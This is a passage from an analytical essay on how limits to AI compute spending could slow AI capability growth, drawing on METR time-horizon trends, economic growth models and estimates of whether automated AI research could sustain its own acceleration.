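|---|---|---|
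| 3.5 times a year (no slowdown) | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| 2.5 times a year | 10 months | 4.9 months |
| 2 times a year | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 1.5 times a year | 22 months | 11 months |
| 1.4 times a year | 26 months | 13 months |
| 1.2 times a year | 48 months | 25 months |

Convergence corresponds to the row for 1.5 times a year, since spending would still grow with the economy. The bottom row shows what would happen if chips improved more slowly once the industry stopped raising its purchases, as one of Nesov's readers feared. Slowing from 1.4 to 1.2 times a year multiplies the doubling time by about 1.8, about as much as slowing from 3.5 to 2 does.

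These are the doubling times the model eventually reaches. Growth in training compute would slow at once, but earlier experiments would sustain algorithmic progress for a while. If algorithmic progress kept its old speed at first, a 7-month doubling time would lengthen only to about 11 months, then gradually rise towards 26.

Whitfill and colleagues ignore this lag because, at present growth rates, half of the remaining adjustment in their model happens within months. But the speed of adjustment in their equation is proportional to the growth of experimental compute, so adjustment would also become 3.7 times slower. If half of the adjustment takes six months now, it would take almost two years after the slowdown. This roughly agrees with another of Nesov's readers, who expected progress to look slower only two or three years after compute growth fell.

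### Adding researchers and moving compute into training

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let algorithmic progress depend on researchers as well as experimental compute. They give researchers a weight of 0.67 and compute a weight of 0.33, again using an estimate for OpenAI. With λ/β at 0.95, horizon growth is proportional to

1.31 × growth of R&D compute + 0.64 × growth of staff

OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6 times a year. The appendix concludes that halving compute growth while staff growth continues would cut horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50, and that the predictions therefore don't change much. If compute starts at 3.5 times a year, the cut comes out slightly smaller, at 42 percent. Faster staff growth reduces it further:

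| Staff growth | Cut in horizon growth if compute growth halves | New doubling time if compute slows from 3.5 to 1.4 times a year, starting from 7 months | The same, starting from 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff have no effect (main model) | 50% | 26 months | 13 months |
| 1.6 times a year | 42% | 18 months | 9 months |
| 2 times a year | 39% | 17 months | 9 months |
| 3 times a year | 35% | 14 months | 7 months |

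Including researchers makes a modest difference when compute growth halves, but a large one when it falls to 1.4 times a year. If staff triple every year, the doubling time is little more than half the main model's.

But a company short of money for chips seems unlikely to keep doubling or tripling its staff. If staff growth fell from 2 to 1.05 times a year as compute slowed, a 7-month doubling time would become 31 months, longer than in the main model. Whitfill and colleagues make a similar point, because the same investors pay for both staff and compute. The lower rows of the table would make more sense if AI systems counted as staff, because a company can add them without hiring anyone.

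Another appendix drops the assumption that training and experiments keep fixed shares of R&D compute. If a company raised the share used for final training runs from 10 to 50 percent, leaving less for experiments, the model's elasticities imply that the time horizon would eventually make a one-time gain of 0.7 doublings. That equals about a year and a half of progress if the horizon is doubling every 26 months. If experiments lost no compute, the gain would be slightly more than one doubling.

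### METR's faster trend in 2026

Since the paper came out, METR has found much faster growth. In January, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. With the old tasks, the last two figures were 165 and 109 days.

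In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months (110 days). Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The horizon is therefore growing at nearly twice its long-run rate, and most of the change probably dates from 2024. This weakens the starting point of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, because the horizon may not have grown at a constant rate even in the period the model covers.

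If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, growth in R&D compute must have sped up too. For the horizon's doubling time to fall from 7 months to 3.6, R&D compute growth would have to rise from 3.5 to about 11 times a year. Nobody publishes a full series for R&D compute, but several measures approximate it. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, covers what Anthropic and OpenAI spend on research and serving customers. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, covers all working AI chips since 2022, and Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, covers the latest year. The table converts spending into compute by assuming that price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 a year.

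| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| World computing capacity, latest year (Li) | 2.6 times | 9.2 months |
| World computing capacity since 2022 (Emberson) | 3.3 times | 7.3 months |
| OpenAI's compute (You) | about 4.2 times | 6.1 months |
| World capacity for running AI agents, latest year (Li) | 4.6 times | 5.7 months |
| Anthropic's compute (You) | about 5.6 times | 5.1 months |
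| Needed to explain METR's trend | about 11 times | 3.6 months |

None of the measures grows fast enough to explain the full increase in the horizon's growth rate. Anthropic's comes closest, and would explain about 40 percent of it. But Anthropic's spending has grown fourfold a year on average since 2023, and steady growth, however fast, can't explain an acceleration. Growth across the industry seems to have slowed. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

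The row for running agents matters because companies increasingly train models through reinforcement learning, in which models attempt tasks and are rewarded for success. Much of this training consists of running the model, so ordinary measures of computing power may understate how fast useful compute has grown. Even so, growth of 4.6 times a year gives a doubling time of 5.7 months.

### Whether the acceleration is real

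Uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks doesn't seem to explain the faster trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and allowed for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and estimated times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The analysis could not rule out that METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would bias the results.

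The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 (1.2 doublings) in either direction. A slowdown would make errors in today's measurements matter more, since 1.2 doublings take about four months at the current pace but would take 16 months if the doubling time were 13 months.

Another problem is that some doublings are easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. An AI system can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading systems passed through this range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025. Some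 of the fast growth in 2024 was probably due to the time-horizon scale itself. It also means that ε was not constant, although the Whitfill, Snodin and Becker model requires it to be.

This can't explain the growth that followed. The best horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, doubling every 4.2 months on average. All of that growth was above Fithian's easy range.

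Growth over the latest year looks less dramatic. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calculated that the 2019–2025 trend led to a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, which puts 27 hours about half a doubling ahead of schedule. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. Reaching 27 hours twelve months later would mean doubling every 5 months, about the rate expected from Anthropic's compute growth. However, these comparisons mix old and new tasks, and METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the old ones. The 3.6-month figure is probably the better guide, but the excess over the model's prediction could be smaller than it looks.

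### What else could have sped up progress

Companies have put a lot of reinforcement learning into tasks whose answers a computer can check, which are also the kind METR uses. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of AI capability, all focused on programming and mathematics, and cautioned that other abilities may not have sped up as much. On this explanation, progress accelerated because companies devoted a larger share of their R&D compute to the kind of tasks METR measures, without total R&D compute having to grow faster. That share can't keep rising indefinitely, so this source of acceleration is limited.

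Another possibility, which Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that one strong result in 2026 reflected an unusually large increase in training compute that a company could not repeat. The model would fit such a jump, but it would predict a return to slower growth afterwards.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times if other companies' models were included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of it. Outsiders cannot easily check these findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that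 METR considered most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

This finding doesn't directly refute proportionality, because the model concerns all R&D compute and METR ruled out only training compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Counting that increase, Tadepalli puts AI's contribution below half. Tadepalli weights labour at 0.55 and R&D compute at 0.45. Compute therefore still matters a great deal, but the main model's assumption that labour has no effect looks wrong.

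Simple proportionality therefore fits the trend up to 2025 better than it fits 2026. The forecast after a slowdown depends on what happens to the additional growth. Suppose compute growing 3.5 times a year still accounts for a 7-month doubling time, and something else accounts for the rest of the current 3.6-month pace. If compute growth then fell to 1.4 times a year, there would be three possible outcomes:

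- If the additional growth continued unchanged, the doubling time would be about 6 months.
- If it shrank in proportion to compute growth, the doubling time would be 13 months.
- If it disappeared, the doubling time would be 26 months.

The middle figure looks most reasonable if AI assistance needs experiments to be useful, as in Tadepalli's calculation. If reinforcement learning on checkable tasks caused most of the acceleration and can add little more, 26 months is more likely.

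### How the faster trend changes the dates

A slowdown delays only the milestones that AI has not reached when the slowdown begins. The table starts from a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 and assumes that compute growth falls from 3.5x to 1.4x a year at the start of 2029, that this drop takes full effect immediately, and that a working year is 2,000 hours.

| Horizon at 50 percent reliability | 7-month doublings, no slowdown | 7-month doublings, with slowdown | 3.6-month doublings, no slowdown | 3.6-month doublings, with slowdown |
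|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2028 | 2028 | 2027 | 2027 |
| One year | 2030 | 2034 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Ten years | 2032 | 2041 | 2029 | 2031 |

Whitfill and colleagues expected one-month tasks in 2033 under OpenAI's plans, but in every column these tasks arrive before the slowdown. If METR's latest trend lasts even another year, the paper's headline forecast will be about six years too late. The slowdown still matters for longer tasks, but on the faster trend it delays ten-year tasks by two years instead of nine.

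The delays would be much longer for the work that companies need done. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared an extrapolation of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. The extrapolation gave an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam found this to be 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied.

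Real work includes vague requests and problems that depend on knowing the company, so time horizons measured on it are not directly comparable with METR's. But METR has also found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. Going from a 12-minute horizon to a one-month horizon takes 9.7 doublings. That would take between five and six years if each doubling takes 7 months, and 21 years if each takes 26 months.

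## Economic models in which AI raises its own spending limit

Doubling times of 22 to 26 months rest on the assumption that AI spending grows little or not at all once it reaches its ceiling. But if more capable AI makes the economy larger, a fixed share of GDP pays for more compute, which makes AI more capable still. Economists have built several models of this loop. The models differ mainly in how much extra output more capable AI would bring.

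### How little faster growth delays convergence

Suppose world AI investment starts at 0.9 percent of output, as in 2026, and grows 50 percent a year after inflation until it reaches a ceiling of 5 percent. If world output grows 3 percent a year, this takes

ln(5/0.9) / [ln(1.5) − ln(1.03)] = 1.715 / 0.376 ≈ 4.6 years

If output grows 10 percent a year, the denominator falls to 0.310 and convergence takes 5.5 years. More than tripling the world's growth rate thus delays convergence by about one year.

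Faster growth has a larger effect after convergence, when AI spending grows at the same rate as the economy. In the table, price-performance is assumed to improve by a factor of 1.4 each year. The doubling times start at 7 months and come from the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

| Growth in world output | Time until AI reaches 5% of output | Growth in compute afterwards | Capability doubling time afterwards |
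|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 4.6 years | 1.44 times a year | 24 months |
| 10% a year | 5.5 years | 1.54 times a year | 20 months |
| 20% a year | 7.7 years | 1.68 times a year | 17 months |
| 30% a year | 12 years | 1.82 times a year | 15 months |

Even if output grew 30 percent a year, a rate no large economy has ever sustained, AI would improve less than half as fast after convergence as before it.

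### When the loop sustains itself

Models that fix the growth rate in advance leave out the possibility that growth keeps speeding up. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model let investors respond to AI's progress, has since studied this possibility with three economists. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, summarises the resulting 2026 paper. In their model, growth becomes explosive if each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. Some of the return comes from AI doing ordinary work, and some from AI doing research that improves products, algorithms and chips.

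Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write the condition in symbols. They consider five things that AI developers accumulate: better algorithms, training compute, data, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Let *M* be a table with a row and a column for each of them. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the percentage by which the rate of adding to item *i* rises when the stock of item *j* rises by 1 percent. Progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers, if

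ρ(M) > 1

Here ρ(*M*) is the table's largest eigenvalue, a single number for how strongly the five items reinforce one another.

If we leave out data and the compute for running AI researchers, the condition becomes a simple sum. It can reuse two quantities from the Whitfill, Snodin and Becker model: ε, the elasticity of capability with respect to effective compute, and λ/β, the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when experimental compute rises by 1 percent. Let η be the percentage by which output rises when capability rises by 1 percent, and θ the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve because AI that is 1 percent more capable helps with research. Then progress accelerates if

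ε × θ + η × ε + η × ε × (λ/β) > 1

The product εθ measures the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. This loop needs no extra output. The product ηε measures the loop in which output pays for larger training runs, and ηε(λ/β) measures the loop in which output pays for more experiments.

The condition assumes that compute purchases rise in proportion to output, as they do once AI spending has reached a fixed share of GDP. The sum therefore shows whether progress could speed up even with that ceiling in place.

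Whitfill and colleagues put ε at 0.454 and used 0.95 for λ/β. If AI gave no help with research, θ would be zero and the condition would reduce to 0.885 × η > 1, or η > 1.13. Each doubling of the time horizon would then have to multiply world output by about 2.2. But the best horizon rose 27-fold between March 2025 and November 2026, and even if AI use had added 1% to world output in that time, η would be only about 0.003.

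The result is very different for a single company. Cunningham and colleagues point out that output in the model can also stand for one AI company's revenue, which pays for that company's chips. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the best public time horizon rose about fivefold in the year to November. That gives an η of about 1.5, well above the threshold. The estimate is crude, because Anthropic also gained customers for reasons other than better models. But it fits the fact that AI companies have so far financed rapid growth in compute without visibly changing the growth of the world economy, which they can do only while their revenue is a small share of world output.

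AI may also improve quickly without raising output much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI could become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, without becoming much better at running a hospital. GDP growth would then do little to raise compute budgets.

Davidson and colleagues get a far more optimistic answer. They start from the share of tasks that AI can take over in each sector, and combine it with labour's share of income and past returns to research. If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, 13 percent is enough for explosive growth, meaning that output would in theory become infinite in a finite time. Automating 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate.

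Most of the effect has to come from automating research. If capital earns a third of all income, as is commonly assumed, then automating 13 percent of labour raises the share earned by inputs people can build more of, such as machines and AI workers, from 33 to 42 percent. Adding more of these inputs would still bring diminishing returns. Automated research offsets this by making everything more productive, and research on computer hardware has suffered least from diminishing returns. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods.

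The 13 percent figure depends on the strong assumption that plentiful AI work can always make up for scarce human work, so that no remaining human task becomes a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues think real economies do have such bottlenecks. More AI workers would then add less and less, and growth would fade unless AI kept taking over new tasks quickly enough. Even without bottlenecks, an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to reach infinite output. But in one illustrative calculation, also without bottlenecks, fully automating software research and automating a small amount elsewhere leads to infinite output within six years.

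The threshold is therefore of little use for predicting the next few years. AI spending could reach a ceiling around 2030, so the speed at which output responds is what matters, and a loop that is strong enough in principle can be too slow to help by then.

### Why GATE puts optimal investment at $25 trillion

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, is a three-part model that calculates how much the world should invest in AI, given what AI would later add to output. It sets no fixed ceiling on that investment.

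**Compute.** Spending goes to chips, data centres, and research on hardware and software. Let *H* be the computing power that a dollar buys and *S* the factor by which better software multiplies it. A unit of effective compute then costs 1/(*H* × *S*) dollars. Chips already in use benefit from better software but not from better hardware. Rapid expansion costs extra because suppliers cannot increase production quickly.

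**Automation.** A larger training run lets AI do more kinds of work. Using more compute each time a model runs can also widen the range, but only to a limited extent. After training, the remaining compute is used to run "digital workers", whose number depends on how much compute each task needs.

Digital workers, people and ordinary capital produce output. Some of it goes to consumption and the rest pays for more capital and more AI.

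An imaginary planner divides output between these uses to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. With the default settings, the planner would invest about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. That is about fifty times what the five hyperscalers spent on capex that year.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, trace this figure mainly to the value of human work. Employers around the world pay workers about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI produce much of that value. Before interest and the cost of running the AI systems, spending $25 trillion is worthwhile if it brings full automation forward by six months. The planner therefore moves money from ordinary capital into chips long before AI produces much.

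When Epoch AI released the model, it called an immediate investment of 20 percent of world output unrealistic, and it has said that GATE's results are not its own forecasts. The reason it gave is that AI software in the model can replace people in every task, including physical work that would really require robots. The *GATE* paper lists further simplifications. The planner acts for the whole world, whereas real companies compete and keep only part of the benefit. The model also leaves out shortages of training data, regulation and the time that workers need to change jobs. One omission works in the other direction, since GATE has no technological progress outside AI for AI to speed up.

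Potlogea and Ho tried to lower the model's investment figure. They first assumed that AI developers capture only a small part of the value of their research, which barely changed the model's investment for 2025. They then added a 50 percent chance that AI can never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. This cut investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, still some 17 times the actual share in 2026. To explain the remaining gap, they suggested that investors might fear regulation or heavy taxes, but said they could not identify the main cause.

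They nevertheless took the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. This seems a weak inference, because a model that differs from the behaviour of almost every investor by a factor of fifty has probably left out something investors know. Investment has risen a good deal since 2025, but AI companies' revenue and competition explain the rise well enough without GATE.

The growth forecasts are just as extreme. Under the default settings, world output grows 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, even though in GATE, unlike in the model by Davidson and colleagues, the tasks humans still do limit how much the automated ones can raise output. Growth is still 12 percent a year once AI can do 40 percent of tasks, even with the added uncertainty, the lower returns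 to developers and no movement of displaced workers into other jobs. Ordinary growth in 2027 would not refute these results, because they depend on an enormous investment that nobody made.

If the ceiling is 24 percent of world output, and AI spending grows 50 percent a year while output grows 3 percent, AI spending would rise from 0.9 percent of output to the ceiling in 8.7 years, about four years after passing 5 percent. GATE's optimum would therefore delay convergence until about 2035. A longer delay would require the explosive growth as well.

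*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) describes a model called DICE-AI, in which the optimal share of output spent on AI first falls and later rises. It falls because new ideas become harder to find, so each dollar of AI research achieves less. It rises later as AI takes over more tasks and more of the economy's income goes to capital. In GATE, by contrast, the planner invests a huge share at once. In both models, AI can justify spending a larger share of output in the long run, but only GATE supports a huge increase now.

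### Inferring a productivity boom from investment

GATE's planner decides how much to invest based on what AI will be able to do. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) instead take companies' investment as given and calculate how productive the companies must think AI has become.

In the model, each extra unit of capital earns less than the last, and a company stops adding capital when the return falls to the minimum investors require. If productivity rises by a factor *g*, the company wants *g* times as much capital. One can therefore infer *g* from the size of a surge in investment.

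They begin with the five largest hyperscalers, which invested $155 billion in 2022. If this just replaced equipment that was wearing out, and a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies had $155 billion / 0.25 = $620 billion of capital. From 2024 to 2027, Wachter and Wachter expect them to invest $2,452 billion. That money has to replace a quarter of the old stock in the first year, enlarge the stock *g*-fold, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

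2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (g − 1) + 0.75 × g]

Solving for *g* gives

g = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The companies are thus investing as if productivity in the AI sector had risen 2.7-fold. Productivity in the rest of the economy stays the same in the model.

The calculation treats all of the 2022 spending as AI investment, although some of it paid for warehouses and offices. If only half was for AI, and the other half continued at the same level, *g* would be 4.4. The calculation also assumes that the rise in productivity took companies by surprise before 2024. If companies are building partly for breakthroughs they expect later, *g* is smaller. It further assumes that companies on average invest just enough to earn the required return, and that this return did not change.

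The result depends mostly on the last assumption. In this method, higher spending always implies higher productivity, whether or not the spending is wise. Replacing the forecasts for 2026 and 2027 with the more recent $794 billion and UBS's $1.75 trillion would raise *g* to 3.3, but that would only show that companies had become more optimistic. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the investment could be a bubble. Companies may also be overbuilding because each hopes to win the same market, which they cannot all do. To allow for this, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation as if each company expected to be the sole survivor, and got results from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Each company still seems to expect a large gain, but all of them could be wrong.

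Beyond 2027, they assume a 50 percent chance of another 2.7-fold rise in 2029 and the same again in 2030. They chose 50 percent to represent maximum uncertainty and did not derive it from the investment data. The last column of the table shows how long the larger GDP would delay AI spending from reaching any given ceiling, if spending grew 50 percent a year and GDP otherwise grew 3 percent.

| Further rises in productivity | Probability | Total GDP gain from AI | Yearly AI investment afterwards | Delay in reaching a ceiling |
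|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | $441 billion | 2 months |
| One | 50% | 20% | $1,186 billion | 6 months |
| Two | 25% | 58% | $3,192 billion | 15 months |

If AI added 58 percent to GDP within a few years, that would be a remarkable success, but AI spending that grows 50 percent a year would catch up with that gain in 15 months.

The column for later investment shows what happens after 2027, when Wachter and Wachter expect the five companies to invest $1,090 billion. If no further breakthrough follows, investment falls by 60 percent, because companies have finished building and only need to replace old equipment. With one more breakthrough, it ends up 9 percent above the 2027 level. Even a real productivity boom thus justifies a burst of investment followed by a plateau or a fall, and only a series of booms would keep investment growing quickly.

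Wachter and Wachter infer from share prices that such booms have about a 4 percent chance of arriving each year after 2030. The AI sector, and the investment it needs, would then grow about 7 percent a year on average. This is faster than the economy grows now, but only a tenth as fast as hyperscaler capex has been growing.

### The productivity growth needed to sustain rising costs

In *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Martens (2024) estimates that productivity across the advanced economies would have to grow by 3 percent a year until 2030, about twice the usual rate, to justify the spending on AI.

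Martens imagines digital companies that make up 10 percent of the economy and invest $1 trillion in AI. If this raises productivity by 3 percent in the other 90 percent of the economy, GDP rises by 2.7 percent. If the digital companies keep half of that gain, they need to serve economies with a combined GDP of just over $70 trillion to recover their investment in one year. The GDP of all advanced economies was about $75 trillion, so Martens concludes that $1 trillion is a plausible point at which investment would become hard to sustain. Goldman Sachs estimates that the world is investing that much in 2026.

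This test is too strict in one way, because a productivity gain usually lasts longer than a year. In the break-even calculation for data centres, customers must pay about $550 billion a year over the life of the equipment for each $1 trillion of capex. If they pay half of what they gain from AI, they must gain $1.1 trillion a year. In Martens's example, that is a 1.6 percent rise in productivity, about half the 3 percent that the test requires.

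But that gain covers only one year's investment. If capex grows 50 percent a year, the new gain needed each year grows almost as fast, from 1.6 percent for the equipment bought in 2026 to 2.4 percent for 2027 and about 8 percent for 2030. Martens reaches the same conclusion by a different route and thinks that even double-digit productivity growth would only postpone the slowdown.

Martens's cost projections look too steep. They extend the growth in training costs that Cottier and colleagues measured, about 2.4 times a year, to the data centres of at least five companies. In them, investment reaches $2.5 trillion in 2030 and $250 trillion in 2035, which is more than the whole world produces in a year. Martens also gives the 2030 figure as 7 percent of world GDP, but it is 7 percent of the world's total investment and less than 2 percent of GDP. At that share of GDP, $2.5 trillion looks affordable,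 and it is close to what current forecasts imply.

Basil Halperin, one of Davidson's co-authors, addresses the same problem in *Running out of GDP: Straight lines to long timelines*. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Halperin, listed it as forthcoming in September 2026. They cite it for the possibility that productivity may not grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI research. The title suggests that, if present trends continue in straight lines, advanced AI will take a long time to arrive because AI spending will reach the limit of what the economy can supply. Halperin's derivation and the length of the delay are not yet public. The argument is compatible with the conditions for explosive growth, since companies could reach that limit first if automation stays below the threshold or takes effect too slowly.

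### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

Building data centres can raise GDP, and so can using the AI they run, but only the second can raise the limit on AI spending for long.

Building AI already adds to economic growth. Wachter and Wachter cite a Pantheon Macroeconomics estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2 percent growth in US GDP in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, or a little over 0.4 percentage points. Carpinelli and colleagues found a similar contribution for earlier quarters after subtracting imports. Without AI, companies' investment in equipment would have fallen.

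This kind of growth cannot raise the limit on the spending that causes it. Suppose AI investment doubles from 0.9 to 1.8 percent of output, and every dollar of the increase adds a dollar to GDP. The larger GDP lowers the share only from 1.80 to 1.78 percent.

The boost also fades as spending approaches its ceiling, because it depends on how much investment rises each year. On Goldman Sachs's forecast for the US, with nominal GDP growing 5 percent a year, the increase in AI investment equals 0.8 percent of GDP in 2027 and 0.4 percent in 2028, before subtracting imports. If investment then stayed at 2.8 percent of GDP, its 2028 share, the contribution would drop to 0.14 percentage points a year.

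The effect of using AI is much harder to find. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about nine in ten said AI had not changed productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. Studies of particular tasks find clear gains. In research that Martens cites, call-centre workers who had help from AI became 10 percent more productive. But one task is a small part of most firms' costs. If a firm spends 5 percent of its budget on customer service, a 10 percent gain there saves about half a percent of the budget.

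The economist Daron Acemoglu added up gains of this kind in 2024 and predicted that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.7 percent over ten years. The mildest scenario in the Wachter and Wachter paper adds 5 percent to GDP by 2030. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Acemoglu started from the tasks AI could do at the time, while Wachter and Wachter started from what companies seem to expect. AI has improved a great deal since 2024, so Acemoglu's figure is probably too low, but there is little sign in the survey yet of a gain as large as 5 percent.

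The gains might arrive late. Martens describes earlier research on a "J-curve", in which measured productivity falls or stagnates before it rises because firms first spend time and money reorganising around a new technology. Some benefits never appear in GDP. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of how much money people would accept to give up AI chatbots, which found that users gain substantially more than AI companies earn. Those gains don't pay for chips unless the companies find a way to charge for them.

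The executives in the survey expect more from AI over the next three years, with average predicted gains of 1.4 percent in their firms' productivity and 0.8 percent in their output. If the whole world gained that much output, annual growth would rise by less than 0.3 percentage points. If AI spending grew 50 percent a year, that extra growth would delay it from reaching 5 percent of world output by less than two weeks.

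## Whether automated AI research can replace growth in computing power

AI could also keep improving under a spending limit by finding better algorithms, which make existing chips more useful and cost almost nothing to copy. In the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, however, this can do little to offset the limit, because algorithms improve only as fast as companies add computing power for experiments.

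Before a slowdown, training compute grows about fivefold a year and algorithms improve about threefold, so effective compute grows about 15-fold. If convergence cuts compute growth to 1.5 times a year, algorithms have to improve tenfold a year to make up the difference, which is 2.1 times their old speed (ln(10)/ln(3)). AI would therefore have to slightly more than double the pace of algorithmic progress and keep it there while computing power for experiments grows much more slowly.

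### The core loop and its three elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues treat AI speeding up AI research as the core feedback loop. They ask when this loop produces an acceleration that can sustain itself without additional chips or human researchers. Progress could stay fast for some years without such an acceleration, but it would eventually slow down.

Automating all AI research would not be enough by itself. AI researchers also have to improve quickly enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. The condition is

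return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1 percent. The other two elasticities measure how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. If the product of the three is 1.2, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms leads to a further 1.2 percent improvement, and each round is larger than the last. If the product is 0.8, each round is smaller and the acceleration fades. The condition leaves out the loop through GDP, which the economists expect to be slower.

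They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, and estimate two of the elasticities from past data:

- **Return to research: 1.** Algorithms improved about threefold a year. Staff and experimental compute each grew about threefold too, so research effort and its results grew at the same rate.
- **Response of capability to algorithms: 6.5.** Models trained with twice as much compute score about 4.5 points higher, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms twice as good have the same effect.

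There is almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to capability, but the size of the response needed can be calculated. It has to exceed 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 0.15, so one more point on the index must raise research effort by more than 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make the company's whole research operation more than 15 percent more productive.

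The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or 9 percent a point. Research effort would have had to rise almost twelvefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

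### How far the calibration can be wrong

Each row of the table changes one assumption. If the estimated gain is larger than the required gain, the acceleration sustains itself.

| Changed assumption | Required gain per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improved tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort grew fivefold a year | 23% | 9% |
| AI made staff twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
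| Staff account for a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |

A different estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress could by itself reverse the answer. The estimate of threefold a year covers only pretraining. A 2026 Epoch AI estimate for all stages of training is tenfold a year, which would mean that the acceleration already sustains itself.

Most of the other errors would make the acceleration less likely. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year. The fourfold productivity gain comes from asking Anthropic's own staff, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found a gain of 1.4- to 2-fold. Staff are also only one input to research. If they account for a third of it, which is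 roughly their share of training costs in Cottier and colleagues' estimates, a true fourfold gain would raise total research effort by only about 60 percent.

However, 9 percent is an average over almost all of the time coding agents have existed, and recent points probably raised productivity more than early ones. If staff productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of the last four would be worth 17 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out reaching the threshold in the near future.

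Their paper also suggests estimating the gain from spending by multiplying the share of the research budget that pays for running AI researchers by how much one point of capability adds to those researchers' work. Older data suggest that each point adds 15 to 30 percent. Even at 30 percent, running AI researchers would have to take more than half of the research budget to reach the threshold. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, but the rest of the budget would have to cover staff and experiments, so the condition looks hard to meet by this method too.

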